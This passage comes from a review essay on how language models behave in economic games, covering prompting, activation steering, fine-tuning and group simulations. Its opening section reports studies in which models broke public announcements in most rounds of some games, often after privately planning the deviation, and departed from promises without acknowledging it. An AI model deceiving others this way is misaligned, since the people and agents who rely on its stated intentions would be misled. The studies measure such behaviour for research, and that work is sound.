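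Public promises are even less reliable. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five identical models played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 97% of the time in the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits the bill equally and each member gains by ordering the expensive dish. It broke them 15% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 62% across the games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10% to 99%.

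Some broken promises were unselfish. In the diner's dilemma, Llama announced that it would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one almost every time. Its groups therefore did better than those of GPT-5.2, which always ordered the expensive dish. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round of that game but only 6% in the second, after seeing the results.

The private plans predicted behaviour much better. In the games with the most broken promises, the plan had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. In a game where one player must volunteer to bear a cost for the group, however, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises appeared in its plans. The procedure may have encouraged planned deception, because it asked each agent to state its intended action and its intended announcement separately, which suggests that the two could differ. A version that asked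 only for the intended action would show how often models plan to deceive without this suggestion.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models announcements that the researchers had written. The models departed from them in 56.6% of one-shot scenarios, mostly without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This measures whether a model treats words attributed to it as binding, and is weaker evidence of a gap between its own intentions and actions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) used intentions that the agents declared themselves in a game about sustainability. Agents without permission to lie acted against 44% of their declarations for the next turn, compared with 65% for agents with permission. Some of those declarations were threats that the agent never carried out, so a false statement could leave the other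 players better off than a true one.

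## Changing the model instead of the prompt

What a model writes about its motives often fails to predict its choices, so some researchers look for a cause inside the model. They keep the prompt fixed, change the model's internal activity or trained parameters, and see whether it becomes more generous. They can then test whether a role prompt works through the same mechanism. If it does, the prompt's effect is more likely to carry over to other games, because the model may use that mechanism there too. If it doesn't, a model prompted to be altruistic and one altered to be altruistic could behave alike in one game and differently in another.

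### From one changed word to a set of features

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each number mixes many kinds of information. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to express each list as a sum of a few *features* from a very large set. Features are easier to interpret than single numbers because they often match a recognisable idea, such as an equal split.

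Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model that it was a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker and asked how much of $100 it would give another player, allowing only the amount as a reply. The average gift was $49 with "generous" in the prompt, $22 with "selfish" and $46 with neither word. They calculated these averages from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, so it could not reason first.

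To find the relevant features, they subtracted the model's activity under the selfish prompt from its activity under the generous one, and scored each feature by how strongly the difference pointed in its direction. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts that changed the sum or the phrasing, or used "prosocial" or "egoistic" instead. They kept only features that scored highly with the same sign in all nine pairs, and selected the top 2,048 out of more than eight million.

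A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the gift. To test for an effect, Zhang and colleagues used *activation patching*, in which they ran the model with one prompt but replaced the values of the chosen features with those recorded under the other. The largest effect came from the 328 features that were more active on reasoning questions, such as school mathematics, than on quick judgements about sentiment or stereotypes. Giving these features their values from the selfish prompt lowered the gift under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with 328 features picked at random from the chosen features that fitted neither type of question lowered it by 0.6 points.

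This is the most direct evidence that a role prompt works through identifiable features, since the values came from the role prompts themselves. But this group accounts for just over a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts.

The name "altruism features" may also overstate their link to altruism. The word "generous" raised the gift by only about $3, while "selfish" lowered it by about $24, so "selfish" accounts for most of the difference. Based on the words that each feature made more likely, Zhang and colleagues classed 67% of the strategy-related features as self-interested and 33% as related to fairness.

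### Altruism or a larger number?

Patching requires a second prompt to copy values from. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the differences in the classified features into a single direction for each layer, which they could add under a neutral prompt. This is *activation steering*:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model towards its state under the generous prompt, and a negative α pushes it towards its state under the selfish prompt. In the dictator game, positive values moved gifts towards an equal split and negative values moved them towards zero.

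The same direction also changed behaviour in games that were not used to find it. In a trust game, the model sent 16% of its money without steering, 43% with α = 1 and 3% with α = −1. Contributions to a public goods game and offers in an ultimatum game also rose and fell as expected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model may reuse some internal representations across different social decisions.

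However, positive steering also raised the smallest offer the model would accept as a responder in the ultimatum game. Altruism can't easily explain this, because someone who cares more about the proposer's payoff should accept smaller offers. A preference for equal splits would explain both this result and the larger gifts.

A simpler explanation is that the direction makes the model write larger numbers. In all these games, the "generous" answer was the larger number, because the model stated how much to give, send, contribute or demand. Zhang and colleagues found that steering hardly changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and if the model already gives that answer with high probability, steering could leave it unchanged and still change an open choice. Asking how much the model would *keep* would be a better check, since a more generous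 answer would then be a smaller number.

### A direction built from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built their direction without using any games, so each game they ran tested whether it transferred. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen 2.5 7B answered each dilemma under five instructions to put others first and five to put itself first. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic the answers were, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs where the altruistic answer scored at least 50 out of 100 and the selfish one scored less.

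They recorded the model's average activity over each answer at layer 20 of 28. The altruism direction, *x*, is the average difference over the pairs they kept:

*x* = average of (activity in the altruistic answer − activity in the selfish answer)

During a game, they added β*x* to the activity at that layer, where β sets the strength. They tested this in dictator, trust and ultimatum games, a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players fish from a lake whose stock can collapse, and an "apology" game in which the model could compensate someone it had harmed.

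In the dictator game, Qwen gave an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 at β = 3. It also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. Negative steering had a much weaker effect. Down to β = −2 it made the model slightly more selfish, but beyond that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games went up again.

Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line inside the model. The model's default behaviour could also explain at least part of the asymmetry. Qwen gave so little by default that it had little room to become more selfish. Llama's default gift was already close to half, and the word "selfish" produced most of the change. This doesn't explain why strong negative steering made Qwen more generous, but general disruption might. At high steering strengths in either direction, the answers became less coherent, the stated reasons sometimes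 didn't match the choice, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

When Sun and Zhang ran the games with the altruistic instructions and no steering, the model's activity moved along the altruism direction. With the selfish instructions, it stayed close to its default. This shows that measuring activity along the direction can detect the effect of a prompt, but not that the movement caused the larger gifts. Removing the movement while keeping the instruction would test that.

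### Sounding forgiving

Up to moderate strengths, Qwen's justifications changed along with its gifts. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at β = −3. At β = 3, it almost never appeared, and "kind" appeared about once per answer.

Sun and Zhang built a second direction, for forgiveness, in the same way and tested it on partners who had behaved badly, including one who cooperated for three rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and then defected. GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered answers as more forgiving in every game, but the steered model's decisions became less forgiving in the trust game, the costly punishment game and the choice between partners. In the trust game, for example, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it had tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and talk about what it could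 gain by investing.

The forgiveness direction came from written answers that GPT-4.1-mini had rated as forgiving, so it may partly represent forgiving language. That would explain why GPT-4.1-mini rated the written answers as more forgiving while the model's choices became less forgiving. The altruism direction also came from written answers, but it increased the amounts given, so the method can capture more than wording.

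Sun and Zhang also built directions for what the model expects of others. These changed its predictions of the other player's generosity more than the altruism direction did. Such directions could help explain why a player passes in Saponara and colleagues' centipede games, since it might do so because it is kind or because it trusts the other player. If a researcher could raise a model's altruism while holding its expectations steady, the effect of each would be easier to measure. However, the altruism and expectation directions overlap, so steering one would probably affect the other.

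### Training on worked solutions

Steering lasts only while someone adds the direction. *Fine-tuning* permanently changes a trained model's parameters by training it further on new examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to give each of two copies of GPT-4o an explicit preference.

The first copy learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The second learned a "moral" preference based on Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow:

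*u* = (1 − κ) × own payoff against the actual partner + κ × own payoff if the partner followed the same policy

Lu and colleagues set κ (kappa) to 0.5. The formula contains no weight on the partner's payoff, so this player isn't an altruist in the sense of Charness and Rabin. It cooperates because it would do badly if everyone defected.

Lu and colleagues trained each copy on 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move. Every example had different payoffs and a step-by-step solution ending in the best policy under the formula. For most examples, they chose payoffs for which an altruist or a player who dislikes inequality would have acted differently. They then tested both copies on six dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, with 50 runs of each. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

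| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The clearest change is in the second row, where training turned a model that almost always returned cooperation into one that never did. The moral copy, by contrast, mostly plays like the untrained model, so its high cooperation is weak evidence of what it learned.

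The first dilemma (T = 90, R = 45, S = 10) is more revealing because the moral player should always defect in it. This player should return cooperation only if *q*(T − R) is less than 2R − T − S, where *q* is the chance that the partner cooperates first. The left side reflects what the player could gain by defecting, and the right side what both would lose on average if everyone did the same. Here the right side is −10 and the left side is never negative, so the condition is never met. The untrained model returned cooperation in 90% of runs and the moral copy in only 32%, so the copy had evidently learned something about payoffs and not just a habit of cooperating.

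The copy hadn't learned the formula exactly, though. In the second dilemma, R is 55 and the right side is 10. The copy gave a probability of 0.9 that the partner would cooperate first, which makes the left side 31.5, so it should have defected there too, but it cooperated every time. In the other four dilemmas, the formula favours cooperation and the copy always cooperated.

### Preferences that stop at the edge of the training game

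The self-interested copy did much worse outside the game it had trained on. A selfish player should never return money in the trust game, but this copy returned it in 77% of runs when keeping it earned the copy 90 points and in 33% when keeping it earned 80. Keeping the money left the investor with 10 points in the first case and 20 in the second, so the copy seems to have taken the investor's payoff into account.

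In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer left the responder with 10 points, so accepting was the better choice under both formulas for every offer, which ranged from 15 to 40 points. The self-interested copy accepted almost every offer of 30 or more but always rejected the lowest one. GPT-4o without this training accepted the lowest offer in 54% of runs, so training the model to be selfish made it worse at selfish play in this game. Even in the original dilemma, the copy always cooperated as first player, although defecting would have earned it more given its stated expectations of its partner. Lu and colleagues attribute this to training examples in which cooperating first was often the best choice.

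Lu and colleagues also had pairs of identical models set prices as rival firms, in three runs of 300 rounds for each condition. Under a prompt stressing long-run profit, the untrained models charged an average of 1.84, the self-interested copies 1.73 and the moral copies 1.64. The competitive price was 1.47, and 1.93 would have maximised the firms' joint profit. They regard the moral copies' low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences. But their formula leaves out customers, so a firm that imagines its rival charging the same price would want to move towards 1.93. The low prices are therefore not evidence that the trained preference carried over, though they may be good for customers.

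Before training, Lu and colleagues described the two preferences in the prompt. GPT-4o cooperated at high rates under both descriptions, and they concluded that prompting changes surface behaviour without changing how the model decides. This comparison favours training, since the trained copies were trained on 400 solved games and the prompted model was given none. Other prompts have worked on GPT-4o. It stopped cooperating when Sakai and colleagues described it as disagreeable, and it almost perfectly followed Horton and colleagues' instruction to care only about its own payoff.

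### Moral rewards in the repeated game

Researchers can also train a model by *reinforcement learning*, which doesn't require showing it the right answers. The model tries different moves, and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat under several reward schemes. One rewarded the model's own points, another rewarded the two players' combined points, and a third penalised the model for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated.

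The model learned to defect under the first scheme and to cooperate under the second. Under the third, it almost never defected on a cooperator. The selfish version was short-sighted, because steady cooperation with tit for tat earned 3 points a round and mutual defection only 1.

The researchers then tested the trained models on four other games, with new names for the moves. The version that had learned the rule kept following it. This is limited evidence that the rule transferred, because a player who always cooperates also obeys it. The version rewarded for combined points cooperated almost all the time, even in a game where defecting would have produced the larger total. It had learned to make the move that maximised the total in the training game rather than to pursue the largest total in each game. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original move names, the trained models'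 behaviour changed, so part of what they had learned was tied to the labels.

Newer work suggests that the choice of training game matters. *Pedagogical Games* trained models with moral rewards on purely numerical games, then placed them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games. Training on two-player reciprocity games, a family that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, had no such benefit. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded models for reasoning within a chosen moral framework and found that they applied it to new scenarios, though these were questions to answer rather than games in which a partner responds.

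### Prompting, steering and training compared

All three methods can produce large effects, but the effects depend on how the model behaves without them. Steering Qwen with an altruism direction nearly quadrupled its gifts, while prompting Llama to be "generous" barely changed how much it gave. But Llama was already giving almost half, so these results don't show that steering is stronger than prompting.

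The methods may differ most in how they affect a player's response to its partner's moves. Steering adds the same direction whether the partner has just cooperated or defected, so it could raise cooperation in both cases and make an altruist easier to exploit. Training can teach a different response to each, as the reward for not defecting on cooperators was meant to do. A role prompt leaves the response up to the model. These are predictions, because neither steering experiment had the model play a full repeated game, and Sun and Zhang only gave it a history and asked for the next move.

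Transfer to new games is also hard to compare, because the studies used different tests. The steering directions changed behaviour in several games they were not built from, but the steering studies tested only whether behaviour moved in the expected direction. Lu and colleagues' self-interested copy faced a stricter test, and it did not follow its own formula in two new games. It would have passed the looser test in the trust game, where it returned money less often than the untrained model. Nobody has checked whether a steered model's gifts in different games fit a single weight on the other player's payoff.

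The only known side effect of steering is that answers become incoherent at high strengths. Fine-tuning did little visible harm in Lu and colleagues' tests. The model became more resistant to attempts to bypass its safety training, showed less social bias and made fewer unnecessary refusals, while its accuracy on short factual questions hardly changed. The steering studies didn't run these tests, so the lack of reported harm is little evidence that steering is harmless on these measures.

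No published study seems to have applied all three methods to the same model, or to have repeated the steering and utility-based training experiments on current models. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and the version of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues used all date from 2024. Comparing the methods on one model would require openly available parameters, since outsiders can't steer GPT-4o. Researchers could adjust each method until it produced the same average gift in a dictator game, then have the model play with Phelps and Russell's four scripted partners. They could also subtract the altruism direction while the model plays under a philanthropist prompt. If cooperation then fell to its default level with every partner, and the model still answered factual questions about the game correctly, that would be good evidence that the prompt and the direction work through the same mechanism.

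## Written strategies and groups of agents

A game played move by move shows only how a model reacts to the situations that happen to arise. Researchers can instead ask the model to write down its whole strategy before the first round. They can then read the strategy, test it and run it in groups of hundreds of players, where asking a model for every move would cost too much.

### From an attitude to a program

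In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model first described its strategies in ordinary language. GPT-4o then turned all the descriptions, including Claude's, into Python programs so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. When a program was faulty, the researchers repaired it if the intention was clear and replaced it otherwise.

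Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompt styles. In the default style, the model just wrote a strategy. In the "refine" style, it then criticised and rewrote its first attempt. In the "prose" style, it wrote a general plan for a situation such as a trade negotiation before being told about the game.

In the tournament, every strategy played every other for 1,000 rounds. A player scored 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The table shows how often GPT-4o's default strategies cooperated.

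| Player's attitude | Aggressive opponent | Cooperative opponent | Neutral opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

The word "aggressive" clearly changed the strategies, but "cooperative" hardly did, because the neutral strategies already cooperated almost all the time with opponents that weren't aggressive. Most cooperative and neutral strategies were broadly tit for tat.

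The aggressive strategies averaged only 2.09 points a round against cooperative opponents, while cooperative strategies earned 3.00. They still finished ahead of those opponents, who averaged 1.55. That result would satisfy a competitor who wants a lead, but not a selfish player who wants points. "Aggressive" describes the competitor better, so these strategies may follow the prompt well. After GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones cooperated more and earned 2.57 against cooperative opponents, which brought them closer to sensible selfishness.

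Willis and colleagues also ran games in which each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by accident. Under these conditions, two unconditional cooperators would average 2.89 points, and two tit-for-tat players about 2.25, because each accident sets off a series of retaliations. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 with each other. Claude's had cooperated almost perfectly without accidents, but with them they averaged 2.07, less than tit for tat. With the prose prompt, Claude's average rose to 2.51.

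### Checking a policy against every history

Suppose a model in a philanthropist role writes this rule: "Give every time, but stop for good once the partner has let me down twice." As a program, it might look like this:

```
defections = number of earlier rounds in which the partner defected
if defections < 2:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

This program makes no random choices, so its partner's moves determine its own. That reduces the 1,365 decision points of a six-round game to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 histories, which a computer can check instantly. The program cooperates in 21 of them. With Phelps and Russell's scripted partners, it would cooperate in two rounds with the constant defector and in all six with each of the other three.

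The check can also reveal ambiguous wording. "Twice" could mean twice in total or twice in a row, and the two readings lead to different choices in 11 of the 63 histories. In the shortest of these, the partner defects, cooperates and defects again. None of the four scripted partners would produce such a history against this player, so a test with those partners could not distinguish the two readings.

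A 1,000-round game has far too many possible histories to test them all, but a researcher can see from the code that this rule depends on a single count. If a program makes random choices, the researcher has to run it many times on each history to estimate how often it cooperates.

However, checking the program doesn't show how the model would play if it chose each move itself. A model reasons once from the rules when it writes a strategy, but has to interpret a growing record when it plays move by move. It may lose track of that record or fail to act on what it has noticed, as GPT-4 did with an alternating partner in Akata and colleagues' games. The prompt can also influence the strategy. In a follow-up study, the prompt asked what the strategy would do in the last round, which may have encouraged the model to treat that round differently.

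An experimenter could test how closely a model's written strategy matches its own play by having it write a program for a role, then play that role against the same partners. Neither study by Willis and colleagues reports this comparison, so their results apply to models that write policies and may not apply to chatbots that decide each move as they play.

### Selfish and collective programs

The follow-up, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models in three group games. In the public goods game, each player keeps one point or contributes it, and everyone receives an equal share of double the total contributed. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the shared-resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and heavy harvesting can destroy it. Players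 see how many others cooperated in the previous round, but not who.

Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game and coded them itself. To avoid relying on one word, the researchers used four for the collective attitude (altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial) and four for the selfish one (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested and selfish). They then ran every program through all 5,461 possible histories of a seven-round game with three opponents. Each cell shows average cooperation with a collective attitude on the left and a selfish one on the right.

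| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

The attitudes had the intended effect in every case, but these averages mostly describe the last round. The number of histories grows with each round, so 4,096 of the 5,461 (75%) lead up to round seven, when the selfish strategies almost always defect. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' did in every earlier round, but the 14% average doesn't show this.

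The choice of word mattered in one game, the shared-resource game, where all three models' strategies for "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to the other unselfish ones. The last round may partly explain this. A group gets the largest total harvest by holding back until the last round and then taking everything, so a strategy that maximises the group's total would look selfish in most of the histories.

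### What one selfish member does to a group

Willis and colleagues print the most typical program for each model and attitude in the public goods game, so readers can work out how these programs would treat a free rider. In a group of four, GPT's typical collective program cooperates if at least two players, including itself, cooperated in the previous round. Gemini's requires at least two players besides itself to have cooperated. Claude's always cooperates if at least half of the other players did, and otherwise cooperates with a probability that falls to 25% if none did.

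One constant defector would therefore not change how three copies of any of these programs play. Each copy would earn 1.5 points a round instead of 2, and the defector would earn 2.5. With two defectors, GPT's programs would continue to cooperate, but Gemini's would start defecting and Claude's would sometimes defect.

Larger groups also tolerated some selfish members. In the public goods game, welfare in groups of Claude's or GPT's strategies collapsed when the collective share was around 40%. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every member was selfish, because its selfish strategies cooperated more. Gemini thus produced the best groups but distinguished least between the two attitudes. That may be good for the group, but it is a weakness in a model that is supposed to follow a description.

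In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models played a 20-round game, choosing each contribution as they played. Each model had 10 points per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally. Contributing a point therefore reduced a model's own payoff by 0.2 and raised its partner's by 0.8, so a model that gave its partner's payoff a fixed weight above 0.25 relative to its own would have reason to contribute everything. Each model received a system prompt with an instruction to prioritise collective welfare, an instruction to prioritise its own payoff, or only the rules.

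Reactions to a selfish partner depended on the model and its prompt. When a selfish Llama 4 Maverick suddenly stopped contributing, Qwen3 with a collective prompt largely kept contributing, while Qwen3 with a neutral prompt lowered its contributions to match. GPT-4o's contributions stayed stable or even rose under both prompts, regardless of how Claude Sonnet 4 played, so the collective prompt wasn't necessary for GPT-4o to tolerate a selfish partner.

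Long and Teplica mainly studied whether models play differently when told that their partner is the same model. When both players were selfish, telling them this raised average contributions by 2 to 3 points in the first study. In a second study, with new wording, no reminders of the partner's identity and no request for reasoning, the effect was between −0.6 and +0.5 points. Long and Teplica write that the differences persisted across the studies, but in their own averages for selfish pairs, the effect largely disappeared. They made all three changes at once, so it is unclear which one mattered.

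### A threshold that one player can break

A single defection can do much more damage if a group needs to reach a fixed target. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in such a game: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a stated probability.

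Six players who contribute 2 in every round reach the target exactly. If one of them contributes nothing in the last round, the total is 118 and the group fails. In groups that mixed two models, one player often caused this kind of failure, although groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach the target.

Defecting in the last round is the best selfish move against tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is usually a mistake in this game. If the others have contributed exactly their share and the risk is 90%, the defector keeps 2 more units but lowers its expected savings from 20 to 2.2. Defecting is better only if the risk is below one in eleven. A selfish character that always defects in the last round because the game is ending is therefore applying a habit from the prisoner's dilemma that usually works against its own interest here.

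Huynh and colleagues told the model in one prompt that only its own final cash payoff mattered, which is close to assigning a selfish role, although they assigned no characters. Without that instruction, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, so contributing could only cost them money. Neutral wording did not change this, but stating the selfish goal reduced these contributions for most models.

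When given the selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk, as a selfish player should if the others do the same. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy paid more at each risk level, yet their contributions barely changed. This is newer evidence that a model can work out the payoffs without acting on them. The selfish instruction only partly corrected this failure.

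### If users copy successful agents

A prompted disposition may not last if users replace agents that earn less. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of a user who had earned more. When agents played in groups of 64, only 9 to 19% of users still had agents with a collective attitude at the end, depending on the game, and welfare reached 4 to 23% of its possible range. In groups of four, 18 to 56% of users had collective agents at the end, and welfare reached 57 to 91% of its range. In small groups, some collective agents play only with each other and earn enough that other users copy them.

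Huynh and colleagues found that a larger *population* could have the opposite effect if groups stayed at six players. When the whole population was one group, copying favoured the model that contributed least, because a player always earns at least as much as groupmates who contribute more. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. The two results are compatible because one study enlarged the groups and the other enlarged the population they were drawn from. Both studies simulated how users might behave rather than observing real users.

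### A society without assigned roles

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, asked what models do in a large group when nobody tells them to be selfish or altruistic. They placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. An agent's satisfaction peaked at 1 when its neighbourhood was half full, and fell faster when it was emptier than when it was fuller. The group did best with 25 agents in every neighbourhood, but agents in emptier neighbourhoods could often gain by moving to slightly crowded ones.

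Li and colleagues classified each move by its effect on the agent and on the group's total. An altruistic move raised the total without benefiting the agent, and an egoistic move lowered the total without harming the agent. Moves that helped both the agent and the group formed a separate category, as did moves that hurt both. The table shows the results under the main prompt, without communication.

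| Model | Altruistic moves | Egoistic moves | Share of the best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 14.5% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 54.5% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0% | 100% |

The paper calls the first three models "adaptive egoists" and the other three "altruistic optimizers". The adaptive egoists become more altruistic when agents can post on a shared message board, but they never reached the best possible total. The altruistic optimizers reached it under all three versions of the prompt, with or without the board.

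The difference in outcomes is therefore stable, but the labels describe the individual moves less well. Without the board, Qwen made no egoistic moves under any version of the prompt, but 33 to 62% of its moves hurt both itself and the group, which looks more like miscalculation than selfishness. O3-mini made no altruistic moves in any condition, so it did not adapt in the way its label implies. The percentages may also rest on few moves, since Gemini's figures in the table match 7 altruistic moves out of 13.

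Altruism also required very little sacrifice in this game. In one example, a DeepSeek-R1 agent moved from a neighbourhood of 26 to one of 23. It lost 0.02 points and the others gained 1.42 in total, so any weight above 0.014 on their payoffs would justify the move. Cooperating with a cooperator in Phelps and Russell's game requires a weight of 0.4, so an "altruistic optimizer" from this game could easily refuse to cooperate in theirs.

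Li and colleagues conclude that these tendencies are intrinsic to the models, but their three prompts did not assign different dispositions. All three listed the other residents' recent moves. The second also told the agent to consider what the others might decide, and the third told it to consider how its own choices would affect their decisions as well. The results show that a model's default can persist when the prompt gives more or less social context, but they leave open whether it would persist under a role prompt like the disagreeable description that stopped GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperating in Sakai and colleagues' games. A direct test would be to tell Gemini's agents to be selfish and o3-mini's to be altruistic, then check whether they still belonged to the same types.

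Social context can strongly affect behaviour in other group games. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents contributed about 60% of their money to a public good when contributions were visible and 35% when they were not. Experiments that compare roles in groups therefore have to keep visibility the same for every role.

In most of these games, agents are also told how their actions affect payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, designed a shared-resource game without this information. Agents start with altruistic or selfish strategies, see the results of their harvests, and can punish each other and vote on a rule for the group. The models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation. Learning from harvests is closer to ordinary life than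 reading a payoff table, but an agent that fails to act out its role may have misunderstood the resource rather than the role.

### People who let an agent play for them

The person who writes the role prompt may also receive the winnings or bear the losses. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people acted through simpler programmed agents. People bargained more fairly through these agents, and groups facing a collective risk succeeded more often when members chose or programmed an agent in advance. The review suggests that delegation commits people to a plan, because they can't change course in anger halfway through. Most participants in the collective-risk experiment still said they would rather play without an agent, possibly because individual earnings were very unequal.

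No published experiment seems to have had people write their own instructions for a language model that then plays a social dilemma for them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studies a related question by asking people how appropriate various choices are when a model makes them on someone's behalf. The answers can show what people expect of such an agent, but not whether the agent does what its user meant by "be fair" or "look after my interests".

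There also seems to be no test of whether deployed agents keep to an altruistic or selfish description. Even the evidence that people delegate decisions to language models is uneven, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026). The nearest real case that Willis and colleagues cite is automated crawlers that overloaded small code-hosting sites while collecting training data, taking some offline. The crawlers overused a shared resource, but the case doesn't show what instructions they had or whether a language model chose how they behaved.
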